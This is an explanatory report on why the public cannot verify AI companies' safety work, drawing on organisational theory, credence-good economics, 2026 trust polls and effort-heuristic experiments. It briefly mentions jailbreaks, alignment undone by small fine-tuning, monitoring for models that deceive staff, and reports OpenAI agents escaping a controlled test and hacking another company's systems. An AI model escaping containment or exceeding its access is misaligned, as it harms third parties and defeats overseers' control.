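# Public trust in AI companies' safety work that outsiders cannot check

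## What can outsiders see of an AI company's safety work?

Safety work is what an AI company does to keep its models from causing serious harm. The companies discussed here, also called AI labs, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. These companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, test them for dangerous abilities, build safeguards around them, protect them from theft and sometimes decide not to release them. Outsiders see little of this work directly. They read what the companies publish, use the products and hear about some of the failures. Public trust in the companies therefore depends largely on work that the public cannot inspect.

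Much of the technical work is a loop of training and testing. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) describes this loop for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict the next word in a large body of text, then train it on good answers that people have written to a set of prompts. Other people rank alternative answers to the same prompt, and the developers use the rankings to train a separate "reward model" to predict which answers people would prefer. The reward model scores new answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the original model so that its answers score higher. This is one common method of alignment, the attempt to make a model behave as people want. Red teaming follows, in which testers (people or other AI models) try to provoke harmful answers. The developers train the model again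 on what the testers found, and they may repeat the loop several times before and after release.

Testing cannot prove a model safe, because testers can try only a limited number of prompts out of a practically endless supply. A company that calls its model safe is therefore predicting from a sample. Spelda and Stritecky compare this with ordinary software testing, where even a simple program can have more paths of execution than anyone could ever check. They also point to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to act against its training, and to an experiment in which researchers undid a model's alignment by training it further on fewer than 100 examples. Some defences help, and they cite work from 2025 in which filters on a model's inputs and outputs made jailbreaking harder. But the company's own staff do not fully know how good their safety work is, so even an outsider with access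 to every file would have only an estimate.

Companies tell the public about their safety work mainly through safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card is a report, published with a model, on the model's tests and safeguards. For example, a company might promise in its framework to tighten security around any model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and report in the system card whether testers found that ability in the new model.

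### Effort, output and outcome

Effort is what a company puts into safety, such as staff, hours and computing power. An output is what the work produces, such as a test result or a safeguard. An outcome is the work's effect in the world, such as harm avoided. If a team spends six months building a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents, the six months are effort and the filter is an output. The outcome, which is what the public cares about, is any poisoning the filter prevents.

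In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson used a similar distinction to sort public agencies into four types, based on whether managers can observe their outputs and whether they can observe their outcomes. Wilson's "outputs" are what an agency's staff do from day to day, including effort as well as products.

In a production organisation, managers can observe both the work and its result. Managers at the US Social Security Administration can count the pension payments that clerks process and check that the right people got the right sums. In a procedural organisation, managers can observe the work but not its result. Officers in a peacetime army can watch drills all year without learning whether the troops would win a war. In wartime the same army becomes a craft organisation, because commanders cannot watch their soldiers fight but soon learn whether they took their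 objective. In a coping organisation, managers can observe neither. A police chief does not see how a patrol officer handles a doorstep quarrel, and cannot tell whether the street is quieter because of it.

Wilson (1993), in *The Problem of Defining Agency Success*, argued that the police do not necessarily deserve the blame when robberies rise or the credit when they fall. Response times, arrest rates and clearance rates do not solve the problem, because they measure process and may have no relation to the level of crime. Wilson recommended measuring on a small scale, by picking one neighbourhood, counting the drug dealers or the calls from one address, intervening, and counting again. He thought only a minority of police chiefs would want to do this.

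Safety tasks include all four types. Fixing a jailbreak posted online is close to production work, since anyone can retry the prompt to see whether it still works. Routine testing before a release is procedural. The head of a testing team can read every result but cannot observe the attacks that would have followed if the team had missed something. Shutting down a fraud ring that uses the model is nearer to craft. A manager can hardly supervise how investigators follow scattered leads, but it is clear afterward whether the fraud through those accounts has stopped. Monitoring an internal-only model for signs that it is deceiving employees is coping work. Staff make judgement calls about logs that nobody else rereads, and if they find nothing in a month, the model may be honest or they may have missed the signs.

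Wilson's categories describe what managers can observe, and outsiders can observe less. The head of a testing team sees test results that a newspaper reader cannot, so testing that is procedural from inside the company is coping work from outside it. When the company publishes the results, the reader can see an output but still cannot see the outcome. Publication can therefore move a task from "coping" to "procedural" in the public's eyes, but seldom further.

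An AI company whose readers can see only its outputs faces a temptation to produce what can be counted. Gregory (2000), in *Getting better but feeling worse*, described the same temptation in New Zealand's public service, which was reformed in the 1980s and 1990s. The country's Public Finance Act separated outputs from outcomes in law. Gregory argued that this gave officials a reason to concentrate on outputs, which are generally measurable, at the expense of outcomes, which are often much less so. Sociologists call this goal displacement, because the means become the end. Drawing on Wilson, Gregory doubted that a "production" model makes sense for social work or probation. He declined to give particular examples of the damage, so he reasoned about incentives but did not measure their effect. He did report a finding by the country's State Services Commission that, after years of added reporting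 requirements, ministers and Parliament still found it difficult to get an overview of how a department was doing.

### Safety as a credence good

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson sorted goods by when a buyer learns their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good, which the buyer can inspect before paying, and wine as an example of an experience good, whose quality the buyer learns by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. The seller of a credence good is usually an expert who knows better than the customer what the customer needs, and often still does after the sale (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020).

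Car repair is the standard example. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, note that a mechanic may do too little (undertreatment), do more than the car needs (overtreatment), or do a small job and bill for a large one (overcharging). They cite evidence that experts exploit their position. In a Swiss study, ordinary people were a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations. A US Department of Transportation survey estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary.

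All three faults have counterparts in AI safety. A company undertreats when it releases a model with weaker safeguards than the danger calls for. It overtreats when its safeguards block a nurse's ordinary question about drug doses. The closest match to overcharging is claiming credit for thorough testing after a hurried check.

Outsiders can see some safety work directly. A user who asks a chatbot for help with a crime and gets a refusal has experienced a safeguard. But safeguards against the gravest dangers are credence goods, meaning that buyers cannot judge their quality even after using them. The public is in a worse position than a driver whose car has been repaired. The driver can at least tell whether the car runs, but the public has never seen the catastrophe a safeguard is meant to prevent, so it cannot see whether the safeguard worked. People who have never used a chatbot can also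 be victims of a cyberattack that a chatbot made easier, and because they are not customers, they cannot respond by taking their business elsewhere.

Markets for credence goods can still work well if customers have certain protections. Dulleck and Kerschbamer found that every model in the literature they reviewed assumes either that the customer can verify which treatment the expert provided or that the expert is liable if the treatment was too weak to solve the problem. Both protections are weak for AI safety. Outsiders can rarely verify which tests a company ran, and liability applies only after a harm that someone can trace to the model. Many countries add a third protection by separating doctors from pharmacies, so that whoever prescribes a drug does not profit from selling it. AI companies have no such separation, since each company examines its own model, decides what safeguards the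 model needs, and earns the revenue from selling it.

### What is visible, and to whom

Outsiders can see some parts of an AI company's safety work better than others. The table lists five, from most to least public. A near miss here means an event in which a model or safeguard failed but serious harm did not follow, either through luck or because someone caught the failure late but in time.

| Item | Who can see it | Who can interpret it | What stays hidden |
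|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Anyone | Mostly specialists in testing AI models | Exact test conditions; results the company left out or softened |
| Safety framework | Anyone | Policy specialists, lawyers, patient general readers | Whether managers follow it when it is costly; how they settle unclear cases |
| Internal test | The testing team and some colleagues; sometimes outside testers under contract | Specialists who know how the team ran it | Raw results, failed attempts, how hard the testers tried |
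| Model used only inside the company | Employees with access | Specialists with access to the logs | Often that the model exists; what it may do and who watches it |
| Near miss | Staff who caught it; regulators or affected parties, if the company tells them | Specialists with the logs and the history | Usually the event itself; how close the harm came; whether it had happened before |

Anyone can download a system card, but few readers can interpret the results in it. Suppose the company reports that its model answered 40 per cent of a set of hard virology questions correctly. To interpret that score, a reader has to know how experts score on the same questions, whether the testers gave the model time and tools, and whether the questions cover what an attacker would need to know. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely includes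 the exact test conditions, and rarely lets a reader tell whether the conclusions hold more widely or whether the company toned down bad news.

A safety framework is easier to read because it is a set of promises in fairly plain language. Its weakness as evidence is that it describes only what the company intends to do when a test result is alarming and a competitor is about to release. Managers make the actual decision in a meeting that outsiders don't see.

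If a company publishes results from its internal tests at all, it does so in the system card and chooses which ones to include. Outside testers sometimes take part. According to Brundage and colleagues, they usually work under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and the company can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and whether the findings are published.

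Outsiders can learn even less about models that a company uses only internally, because the public cannot use them and a company that publishes reports when it releases models has no occasion to report on these. Brundage and colleagues stress that such models can still cause harm, and want scrutiny of a company to cover how it uses AI internally. A thief could steal such a model, or it could do damage through the company's own computers.

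Near misses are probably the most informative item in the table and the least visible. When a safeguard fails and an engineer happens to notice before it causes harm, an expert can learn a good deal from the failure about how the company works. If the company does not disclose the failure, outsiders cannot tell that the safeguard didn't work.

### Why the work is hard to observe

AI companies keep much of their safety work secret, and some of the secrecy is justified. A detailed account of how a filter recognises questions about weapons would help people get around the filter. The questions in a test of biological knowledge may be dangerous to publish, and logs contain users' private conversations. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential, and conclude that openness alone cannot produce well-founded trust. They therefore argue for independent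 auditors. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models or promote such assessment, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but it is hard to dispute that many details are legitimately confidential. However, a company can give the same justification for withholding an embarrassing result as for withholding a dangerous one, and the public cannot tell which it is doing.

Lack of expertise is a separate barrier, and it would remain even if companies disclosed everything. Even specialists have not settled on a vocabulary. Red teaming has no agreed definition, as Spelda and Stritecky note; the term covers almost any procedure that might uncover harmful capabilities. Two companies can both report that they red-teamed a model when one hired weapons experts for months and the other ran an automated script over a weekend. A lay reader cannot tell which company did which, and may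 not know that red teaming varies this much.

The last obstacle is that even an expert with full access cannot observe what would have happened without a safeguard, and so cannot know what it achieved. A year without an AI-assisted attack could mean that the safeguards worked, that no capable attacker tried, or that the model could not have helped much anyway. Wilson's police chief has the same trouble explaining a fall in robberies, but can at least count many robberies and compare many streets. The disasters that worry AI companies most are rare or have never occurred, so there is almost nothing to count. Testers can partly get around this by studying a smaller question, such as how a filter affects their own attacks, which they can measure by attacking a model with the filter on and then off. They still have to guess how the filter affects other people's attacks.

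### Trust and trustworthiness

Since people cannot check the work, they have to decide whether to rely on those who do it. Their trust in a company is their willingness to rely on it, which is separate from the company's trustworthiness, or whether it deserves that trust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has pressed this distinction since her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures. She holds that more trust is a poor aim in itself, because people who trust the untrustworthy get hurt. She argues instead for well-placed trust, which people give to those who merit it and refuse to those who do not. An opinion poll can measure how much people trust AI companies, but not whether that trust is well placed.

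The public may distrust a careful AI company because its competitors have behaved badly, or trust a careless one because it presents itself well. Spelda and Stritecky think something like the latter is happening across the industry. In their view, the companies' visible routine of aligning, testing and announcing research programmes made safety claims about AI models acceptable, since the tools themselves cannot deliver the guarantees people want. Their argument about the tools is well supported, but their account of why the public accepted the claims is an interpretation borrowed from the study of how governments manage public fear over migration and terrorism. They did not test it by asking people what they believed or why.

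In a 1995 paper on trust within organisations, Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman gave the most widely used account of what an audience should look for when deciding whom to trust. They defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions whether or not one can monitor or control that party, which closely describes the public's position towards an AI company. They named three grounds for trust. Ability is competence in the matter at hand. Integrity is holding to principles the truster finds acceptable, which includes keeping one's word. Benevolence is wishing the truster well, apart from any profit in doing so.

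Ability, integrity and benevolence are separate grounds for trust, and an AI company can be strong on one and weak on another. Its engineers may be brilliant at finding dangerous behaviour while its executives overrule them, or its staff may sincerely worry about the public but lack the tools to protect it. Ability is also specific to a field, so an impressive chatbot is evidence that a company can build models but only weak evidence that it can restrain them. Outsiders can partly judge integrity by comparing a company's published promises with its later conduct, where that conduct is visible. Benevolence is the hardest to judge from outside, because a company that wants to avoid scandal will do many of the same things as one that cares about the public.

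Different audiences also have different evidence. The general public knows the companies mostly through the news. Users encounter the safeguards directly, but mostly as refusals, and they learn little from a refusal about how the company handles a cyberattack. Lawmakers can summon executives and demand documents, though they often need someone else to explain them. Specialists such as academic researchers and independent testers can read a system card critically and test a released model, but they cannot see unreleased models or internal logs unless the company gives them access. Employees see the most, yet someone on the testing team may know nothing about how the company guards its models against theft, and a confidentiality agreement may stop her from sharing what she does know.

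## How much do people trust AI companies on safety?

Most Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults from 30 September, 3 per cent had a lot of trust in them and 21 per cent had some. Another 29 per cent had "not so much" and 45 per cent had none. In the same survey, 86 per cent supported making the companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed AI development, and 9 per cent opposed it.

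Other polls that month had similar results. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll completed on 20 September, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent disaster*. A CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, conducted between 16 and 18 September, found that people tended to doubt that AI companies would manage the technology responsibly by themselves, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

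The lowest figure comes from Anthropic (2026), which in June published the first results of a survey series on public attitudes. Only 15 per cent of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about the development and use of AI, while 20 per cent trusted the federal government, 19 per cent state and local government, 20 per cent international bodies and 43 per cent independent experts. Anthropic, itself an AI company, has no obvious reason to exaggerate distrust of its industry, though it presented the findings alongside its own proposals for regulation.

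Also in June, the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported that about six in ten adults lacked confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Pew did its interviews in February, and YouGov did Anthropic's in late 2025. Both were done before OpenAI revealed, in the summer of 2026, that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems.

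In October a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The reported results cover the pace of AI, the government's priorities and the political parties, but not trust in the companies. Opinions about pace are a poor measure of that trust, because leaders of the companies were also calling for a slowdown, and a person could agree with them and trust them for saying so.

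### What the questions measure

Pollsters can ask about a company's leaders, its right to decide, its sense of responsibility or its products. The table adds results from two more sources. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) presents surveys by the polling firm Morning Consult, with some results given as net trust, the share of people who trust something minus the share who do not. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) covers trust in information from chatbots and similar tools.

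| What people rated | Wording | Pollster, date and sample | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Trust in "the leaders of AI companies" | Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 September 2026, US adults | 24% a lot or some; 74% not so much or none |
| Precautions | Worry that AI companies "have not gone far enough" to prevent serious harm | Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times, four days to 20 September 2026, 1,277 adults | 73% worried |
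| Right to decide | Trust AI companies "to make decisions about how AI is developed and used" | Anthropic, 1 November to 11 December 2025, 51,993 people aged 16 and over | 15% trust |
| Responsibility | Confidence in US companies "to develop and use AI responsibly" | Gottfried and colleagues, 17 to 23 February 2026, 5,119 adults | 59% not too much or none |
| Responsible use | Whether AI companies "can be trusted to use AI responsibly" | Laughlin, 6 May 2026, 1,048 adults | Net trust of −14 |
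| Brands | Trust each AI brand to "do the right thing" | Laughlin, April 2026, continuous tracking | Average net trust of +8.5 |
| Products | "How much do you trust the information provided by AI?" | NORC, 7 to 9 November 2025, 1,090 adults | 50% a lot or some |

The two Morning Consult polls, about a month apart, got opposite results. More people said AI companies can't be trusted to use AI responsibly than said they can, but when people were asked about AI brands one at a time, more trusted them than distrusted them. The brands include products such as Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, so many people were probably rating a tool they find useful.

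Whether people trust AI companies to make decisions about AI is a separate question. Morning Consult's respondents trusted AI companies more than the federal government to use AI responsibly (−14 against −28), but Anthropic's respondents trusted them less than the federal government to make decisions about AI (15 per cent against 20). The surveys differ in date and method, but the wording of the questions could also explain the different results. Someone may think a company is competent with its own technology but object to a private firm deciding matters that affect everyone, and so would answer no to Anthropic's question however good the company's safety work was.

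Answers to questions about AI leaders depend on whom people have in mind. In a Morning Consult poll for Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, 44 per cent of respondents had no opinion of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Only 18 per cent had no opinion of Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, and 49 per cent viewed him unfavourably. A respondent who thinks of Zuckerberg when a pollster mentions "AI leaders" may be judging two decades of Facebook. On 13 November YouGov (2026) asked, "How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?" The phrase "in general" encourages an overall judgement of character, in which safety may play little part.

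"Responsibly" is just as broad, because a respondent who calls AI companies irresponsible may be thinking of privacy, children's safety or jobs. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, found that 69 per cent expected AI to harm personal privacy and data security over the next ten years, 61 per cent expected it to harm children's safety online, and 58 per cent expected it to harm jobs. Respondents to Anthropic's survey worried more about criminal use, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue", yet much of the companies' least visible work concerns models that might act against their developers' wishes.

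The Reuters/Ipsos question is the closest to safety work, since it is about efforts to prevent serious harm. But worry depends on the size of the danger as well as the quality of the precautions. People who live near a nuclear power station may worry about it even if they think its engineers are excellent. People can also support independent standards for companies they trust, just as most want inspectors to check the airliners they board without much thought.

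Trust in products is the furthest from trust in safety work. Users can check some of a chatbot's facts against other sources, so their trust in its answers rests partly on experience, unlike any trust they have in its safeguards against catastrophe. NORC found that 80 per cent of people who used AI daily in their personal lives had some or a lot of trust in its information, against 20 per cent of people who never used it. The answer options affect the results here too. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 adults conducted between 29 July and 10 August, only 9 per cent were extremely or very confident that information from AI was reliable and factual, and 49 per cent were not very or not at all confident.

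Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27 per cent of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. "Businesses" includes banks, shops and employers that only use the technology, so the figure doesn't measure trust in AI companies specifically.

### What respondents know about safety work

None of the questions above tests what people know about the companies' safety work. Respondents were not asked whether they had heard of system cards, whether AI companies test if their models can help with biological weapons, or which companies let outsiders take part in the tests.

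The closest poll question comes from Reuters/Ipsos, which asked whether people had followed reports that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and for greater oversight and safety standards. About 69 per cent said they had. These reports were about what the companies wanted governments and competitors to do, so a person could follow them closely without learning anything about a company's own tests.

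Other pollsters asked about knowledge of AI in general. In Annenberg's survey, 76 per cent had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about it. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 45 per cent said they knew "a great deal" or "a good amount" about AI. These are self-ratings, and much of what people know may be about homework, job losses or data centres.

In a Morning Consult survey, only 13 per cent agreed that AI companies are sincerely interested in limiting the potential harms of their products. The same share agreed that the companies are upfront about limitations and risks, and the same share agreed that they respond quickly when their products cause harm. But only 33 per cent agreed with the negative statement that the companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about AI risks. Twelve per cent agreed that the companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy,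 and 28 per cent agreed that the people running the companies are not trustworthy, so at least 60 per cent agreed with neither statement.

In Quinnipiac's September poll, by contrast, 98 per cent of respondents rated their trust in AI leaders. Some people may have made up their minds between May and September, but more likely, many who answered "not so much" had no settled view. Someone who knows nothing about a company's safety work can reasonably withhold trust, so the answer is weak evidence that the person has found fault with the work.

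### Whether people tell the companies apart

The public regards some AI companies more highly than others. Anthropic ranked 15th and OpenAI 68th in the 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of the reputations of the most visible brands in America, Axios reported. Reputation scores cover much more than safety. Earlier that year, Anthropic had refused to lift safeguards that prevent the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, but neither Axios nor Harris tested whether the refusal explains its high rank.

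Most people have no opinion of Anthropic. In Morning Consult's tracking for March and April 2026, 73 per cent of respondents answered "don't know" or "no opinion" when asked whether they trusted it to do the right thing. The figure was 80 per cent for xAI, 44 per cent for OpenAI and 32 per cent for Meta AI. A company's good reputation may therefore reflect only the views of the minority who know it.

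Among people with an opinion, the differences in trust are modest. Of all adults, 17 per cent trusted Anthropic and 9 per cent distrusted it, so about two in three of those with a view trusted it. For OpenAI, 32 per cent trusted it and 23 per cent distrusted it, so the share was nearly six in ten. Meta AI's share was slightly lower, and Gemini's was the highest of the four, at over seven in ten. Laughlin suggests that Gemini's rapid rise in Japan is partly due to Google Search, the most trusted brand in that country. If so, people trust an AI model whose safeguards they have never examined partly because they have used the same company's search engine for years.

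### Parties and countries

Republicans and Democrats differ in how much they trust AI companies, and the difference is recent. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that in both 2024 and 2026, 59 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Over that period, the share fell from 60 to 53 per cent among Republicans and those who lean Republican, and rose from 59 to 65 per cent among Democrats and those who lean Democratic. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic's score differed by 1 point between the parties in 2026.

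Republicans' and Democrats' trust in the same companies did not move in the same direction. This suggests that people were not judging only the quality of safety work, unless each group noticed different parts of the companies' conduct. Axios suggests that President Trump's embrace of AI may have reassured some Republicans. That would change how people feel about a company even if it tested its models the same way as before.

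The gaps between countries are much larger. Morning Consult found that net trust in ChatGPT across 28 countries ranged from 80 in Nigeria and 73 in India to 18 in the United States, 11 in the United Kingdom and 3 in Canada. People in different countries may use ChatGPT for different things and read different news about it, but they are rating a product from the same company, so differences in OpenAI's safety work cannot explain gaps this large.

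Americans also have unusually little trust in their government to regulate AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* shows that 31 per cent trusted it to do so responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with an average of 54 per cent. The report also cites a 2025 Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, in which just under half trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. Like Gallup's question about businesses, this question covers far more companies than those that develop AI models.

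In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, found that 84 per cent of respondents feared the government would put partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest. TechRound reports that 89 per cent wanted an independent regulator with powers of enforcement. The British public therefore also distrusts the relationship between the companies and the state, and better testing inside a company would do little to change that.

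### Safety conduct, large technology firms or jobs?

People may distrust AI companies because the companies handle safety badly, and some of the evidence fits that explanation. A third of Morning Consult's respondents thought the companies downplay risks, which is a complaint about how they behave, and most Americans had heard at least some of the safety news by September 2026.

However, distrust was high long before the incidents of 2026. In July 2023 YouGov polled 1,001 people for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution in deploying AI, and 82 per cent did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported the result less than a year after ChatGPT's release, when the companies had hardly any public record on safety to judge. The question was about self-regulation by executives, so it cannot show how trust in safety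 work changed afterwards.

Much of this suspicion may apply to large technology firms in general. In Morning Consult's May survey, net trust to use AI responsibly was −14 for AI companies and −18 for large technology companies. Laughlin also ranked 198 brand categories by the share of people who distrust a brand among those who know it. AI was the tenth most distrusted, almost level with social media. Prescription medicines were slightly more distrusted than both, although drug companies need an outside regulator's approval to sell them. This suggests that outside checks do not guarantee trust, and that distrust can have causes other than a lack of such checks.

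Fear for jobs is the other rival explanation. In Gallup's survey, 79 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years. When CBS News (2026) asked in May what AI companies were trying to do, 78 per cent said replace human workers, and the same share said gain more power for themselves. Most also said the companies were trying to advance science and medicine (71 per cent) and make tasks easier (68 per cent). In Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's terms, these are judgements of benevolence. People can doubt a company's goodwill over jobs without knowing anything about its ability to secure a dangerous model.

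CBS News reported in September that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about other aspects of it, while views did not closely follow age or party. Morning Consult found that lower earners were also more negative, with net trust in AI companies at −22 among people earning under $50,000 and +11 among those earning at least $100,000. The link between job expectations and pessimism does not show that one causes the other, because general unease about AI could produce both. Such unease is common. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

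Fear of job losses also doesn't predict trust in some groups. Anthropic found that people with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 percentage points more worried about job losses than people with a high school education or less. Yet Morning Consult found that college graduates trusted AI brands more than other adults did, the opposite of what we would expect if that fear were the main cause of distrust. Optimism about jobs doesn't consistently match trust across countries either. Stanford HAI reports that over 60 per cent of people in India, Nigeria and Japan expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates. Trust in ChatGPT was very high in India and Nigeria, but in Japan it was only 3 points above the American level.

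The polls contain somewhat stronger evidence of general distrust of technology firms than of fear about jobs, and less evidence that people are judging safety work. Pollsters could distinguish between these attitudes by describing something a company had done, such as delaying a model after a bad test result, and asking the same people about that decision, their jobs and technology firms in general. Without such questions, a company that greatly improved its testing could not tell from a low trust score whether the public thought the improvement inadequate or had never heard of it.

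## Do people take visible effort and openness as proof of good work?

Polls measure existing trust, but in an experiment researchers can change one fact about a piece of work, keep everything else the same, and see whether people's opinion of it changes. Psychologists and management researchers have tested effort this way since the early 2000s, using art, factory work, websites and city services. More recently, others have tested openness, using invented AI companies. In most of these experiments, people gave credit for effort and openness. But repeat studies have often found weaker effects than the originals, and people who admire a worker's effort do not always think the worker is good at the job.

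### Effort as a sign of quality

The effort heuristic is the tendency to judge a thing as better when more effort seems to have gone into it. In *The Effort Heuristic*, Kruger and colleagues (2004) asked people to rate a poem, two abstract paintings and a suit of armour, and people gave higher ratings when they thought the work had taken longer. The researchers told some people that the poet had spent 4 hours on the poem and others that it had taken 18. The paintings were by the same artist, and the researchers switched which one had supposedly taken 4 hours and which 26.

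In the armour experiment, the researchers also varied how easily people could judge quality, and effort influenced the ratings more when quality was hard to judge. This is the most relevant result for AI safety, because outsiders can hardly judge the quality of a safeguard against catastrophe. If the pattern holds for safety work, people are likely to rely heavily on effort when they judge it.

But the evidence for the heuristic is mixed. Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, repeated the experiments with the poem and the paintings. On MTurk, a website where people do small paid tasks, they confirmed the result for the paintings but not for the poem. They then revised the poem experiment and ran it on Prolific, a similar site, with mixed results. They did not repeat the armour experiment, so their work does not test the claim about quality that is hard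 to judge.

One possible reason for the difference is that people who rated the paintings heard two figures and could compare them. People who read the poem heard only one, and may not have known whether 18 hours is a long time to spend on a poem. If a company said it spent 2,000 hours testing a model, most readers would likewise not know whether that was a lot.

Chinander and Schweitzer (2003) studied a closely related error, which they called input bias, in which people judging a result give too much weight to what went into it, such as hours of work. *Surfacing the Submerged State* (Buell, Porter and Norton, 2017) cites this study and Kruger's for the finding that people rate a product or service more highly when they see that someone has spent time on it. A manager makes this mistake if she rates a finished report more highly because its author stayed late, since any improvement the extra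 hours may have made is already in the report.

Crediting an AI company for its effort is less clearly a mistake, because people can't see the result and the effort is some evidence of what it might be. The same red team will usually find more faults in three months than in three days, so an outsider who knows nothing else about two companies could reasonably think a little better of the one that searched for longer.

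Hours worked are still poor evidence of good work, because they don't measure skill or method. A company can spend months on tests that were never likely to find anything, and an outsider who knows only the hours cannot correct for this.

### Effort as a sign of character

*The Moralization of Effort* (Celniker, Gregory and colleagues, 2023) found, across eight studies with 5,502 participants, that people also treat effort as a sign of moral character. The studies covered paid work, personal fitness and charity fundraising. One described two factory workers, Justin and Mark, who both work as fast as they can and each make about six widgets an hour, 96 per cent of which pass inspection. Justin finds the job easy, but Mark finds it hard.

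Participants rated Mark as the more moral of the two, although his extra effort produced nothing. He scored higher on "core goodness", which covers traits such as honesty (d = 0.42), and on "value commitment", which covers traits such as dedication (d = 0.76). Cohen's d measures the difference between two averages relative to how much people's ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

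Tissot and Roth, in *Is it Worth the Hustle?*, repeated this study in the summer of 2024 and analysed answers from 682 people, 392 in Germany and 290 in Mexico. Reviewers approved the plan before the data were collected, a format called a registered report, which makes it harder to adjust the analysis to suit the results. Participants again rated Mark as more moral than Justin, but the difference was smaller. On a seven-point scale, Mark scored 5.23 for core goodness and Justin 4.95, a gap of 0.31 in Cohen's d. The gap in value commitment was 0.23, less than a third of the original.

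The same people rated Mark as less competent than Justin, 5.23 compared with 6.12, the largest difference between the men on any of these traits. Despite Mark's effort, Germans thought the two deserved about the same pay, and Mexicans thought Justin deserved slightly more. Tissot and Roth had expected older people to give more moral credit for unproductive effort than younger people, but found no good evidence that they did.

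*See me, judge me, pay me*, another registered report by Roth, Tissot and colleagues, tested Americans in early 2025. In the work version, 859 participants read about two office workers who process orders equally fast and well. Participants rated the one who found the work hard higher on core goodness (a gap of 0.30) and value commitment (0.37), but lower on competence (0.53). In the care version, 701 other participants read about two people caring for elderly parents. The one who put in more effort scored only slightly higher on core goodness (0.14) and no higher on value commitment.

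Some of these effects depend on which participants the researchers counted. Like Celniker and colleagues, Roth and colleagues excluded participants who did not think that the person who found the task hard was putting in more effort (175 in the work version and 337 in the care version). When Roth and colleagues put them back, the moral effects in the work version shrank by about a third or more. In the care version, the gain in core goodness disappeared, and people rated the person who found the task easy as more committed. A company that describes how hard its staff work therefore cannot assume that everyone will see it as effort.

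The studies also differ on whom people want to work with. Celniker and colleagues found that participants more often chose the harder worker as a partner in a trust game, in which a player does well only if the partner behaves fairly. Roth and colleagues asked participants how satisfied they would be with each worker as an assigned project partner, and participants preferred the one who found the work easy. The two results are compatible if people look for honesty in a trust game and ability in a project. Safety work requires both, because the public needs an AI company that will not lie about a bad test result and can build a filter that works.

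In Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's terms, visible effort seems to improve judgements of integrity and benevolence more than judgements of ability. A company that says its staff worked day and night to bring a model under control may persuade people that the staff care, and also that the model is hard to control. But the competence penalty in these experiments arose when participants knew that both workers produced the same output, so they could infer that the one who struggled had less skill. The public does not know the result of a company's safety work and cannot make that inference, so people might take more effort to mean better work, as in the experiments on art.

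Effort can make people think better or worse of someone. Roth and colleagues cite Bigman and Tamir (2016), who found that more effort makes good actions seem more virtuous and bad actions seem worse. Most Americans think AI companies are trying to gain power for themselves, and someone who believes this could see an elaborate testing programme as a more determined attempt to win over regulators.

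### Showing the work

In the studies described so far, participants had only heard about effort. Operational transparency means showing people the work as it is done for them. A restaurant with an open kitchen does this, as does a travel website that lists the airlines it is searching while the customer waits.

Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, ran five experiments with simulated travel and dating websites. Some versions returned results at once, and others made people wait while showing them the search in progress. People could prefer a site that made them wait, even when both gave identical results. The researchers called this the labour illusion and attributed it to reciprocity, since people who thought a website was working hard for them felt they owed it something and valued the service more.

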